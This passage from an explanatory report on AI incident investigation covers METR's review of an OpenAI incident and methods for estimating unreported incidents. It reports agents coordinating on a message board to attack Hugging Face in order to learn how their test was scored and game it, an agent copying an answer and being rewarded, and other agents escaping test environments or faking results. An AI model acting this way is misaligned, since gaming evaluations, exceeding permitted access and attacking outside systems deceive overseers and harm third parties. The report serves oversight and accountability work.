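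OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could easily miss agents that had used the message board but not joined the attack. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them much more data. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and had spoken with nine OpenAI researchers. The extra data led them to revise their report significantly. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the data, since the investigators had no power to demand it.

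The review found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It also found that the attack was mainly meant to reveal how the agents' test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring. Many people had assumed that the purpose was to steal the answers, but the agents could already produce answers.

The agreement listed seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. All seven concerned the models, their instructions or the test, and none covered how OpenAI's staff had performed. The alert of 27 June fell within the dates under review, but the questions did not cover the decision to let the test continue or OpenAI's planned repairs.

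The agreement also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. The public has to rely on OpenAI for that information. Axios notes that OpenAI's own report described an agent that copied an answer and still received a reward. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI hired CrowdStrike as an adviser.

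OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, although METR's private report contained more than 100. It also withheld some details of how the main research model had been trained and used. METR stated that, except where noted in its report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report also omitted the exact prompt given to the agents. METR described the instructions only in general terms.

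A more serious limit was that the investigators couldn't run the research model, which was behind about 95% of the agents in the OpenAI incident. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. METR therefore couldn't rerun the model with altered evidence, as Anthropic did with its own models. Those reruns led Anthropic to change its explanation of why its models had attacked real companies.

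The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so. In one case, the model failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but could not rule this out.

METR acknowledged that, while drafting the report, it knew companies might stop inviting outsiders if the experience went badly for them, and that this influenced some of its judgement calls. It still stood by its conclusions. The NTSB faces less of this pressure because it doesn't need Boeing's permission to investigate the next accident.

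According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to track incidents systematically, have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, and let those researchers run the models and study the training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

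METR's president, Chris Painter, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Congress could give an investigator the power it now lacks to enter without an invitation.

### Estimating what nobody reports

Even a well-run agency can investigate only the incidents it hears about. It can estimate how many it is missing if two separate channels cover the same kind of event. Suppose that in one year an AI company's staff report 40 incidents, its automated monitors record 30, and 12 appear in both lists. Staff therefore reported 12 of the 30 incidents that the monitors caught, or 40%. If they also reported 40% of all incidents, the total is

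40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The company knows of 58 of these (40 + 30 − 12), so about 42 are missing. The overlap of 12 is small, so chance alone could put the true total between about 65 and 130.

The calculation assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that an incident reported through one is no more or less likely than any other to be reported through the second. This is often false, because some incidents are easier for everyone to notice.

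Suppose there really are 100 incidents, half of them obvious and half subtle. Staff report 30 of the obvious ones and 10 of the subtle ones, while the monitors catch 25 and 5. If the channels are independent within each group, about 15 obvious incidents and one subtle incident will appear on both lists. The estimate is then

40 × 30 / 16 = 75

which is 25 too low. The company can reduce this error by estimating each group separately:

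obvious: 30 × 25 / 15 = 50

subtle: 10 × 5 / 1 = 50

This gives the right total, but half of it now depends on a single incident that appeared on both lists.

The estimate can also be too high. Staff may not bother to report an event if they know that a monitor has already flagged it. If that cut the overlap from 12 to 6 while the two lists stayed the same length, the estimate would double to 200. The overlap also shrinks when nobody notices that two differently worded reports describe the same event.

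For AI, an estimate that is too low seems the greater danger. Staff and monitors will both notice a break-in that crashes a server, but both may miss a model quietly copying a file. A company should therefore usually treat the estimate as a minimum.

Anthropic's first search of its own records found three incidents, and a much larger search in September found the same three and one more. The formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that the two searches together found every incident. But AI agents did much of the reading both times, so both searches could have missed the same incidents.

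METR used similar reasoning to check whether OpenAI had given it enough transcripts. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. From this, it estimated that the agents whose transcripts it had were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The check couldn't detect agents that communicated only elsewhere.

Wildlife strikes show that such estimates depend on what they cover. The 91% figure mentioned earlier comes from a 2015 study by wildlife expert Richard Dolbeer, which the FAA cites. It applies to strikes on commercial aircraft from 2009 to 2013 at airports certified for passenger service. For strikes that caused damage, the figure was 93%.

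Yet Avionics Today's *FAA Wildlife Strike Report Sees Increased Reporting* (2015) describes a report by Dolbeer that found people reported only 47% of strikes in the same years, up from 42% in the previous five. The lower figure may include private and business flying, where people report less. If those flights produced 15% of all reports, as they did in 2024, then for both figures to be right, people must have reported only about one in eight of the strikes on them. Private and business aircraft would also need to have had more strikes than commercial ones, which seems doubtful. The two figures may therefore also differ in some other way, and the 91% should not be quoted as the rate for aviation as a whole.

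The evidence that reporting has improved is better. The Flight Safety Foundation (1999) counted an average of 2,421 reported strikes a year from 1991 to 1997, about a ninth of the number in 2024. At passenger airports, reported strikes per 100,000 take-offs and landings more than tripled between 2000 and 2024, from 12.7 to 41.3, but the rate of damaging strikes hardly changed, from 1.40 to 1.46. The average weight of the reported birds fell by 64%. The FAA concludes that people have become more willing to report strikes with small birds that do no harm.

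An AI regulator could look for the same pattern. If reports of harmless logins tripled while serious break-ins stayed level, this would most likely mean that companies had become better at noticing and reporting small problems.
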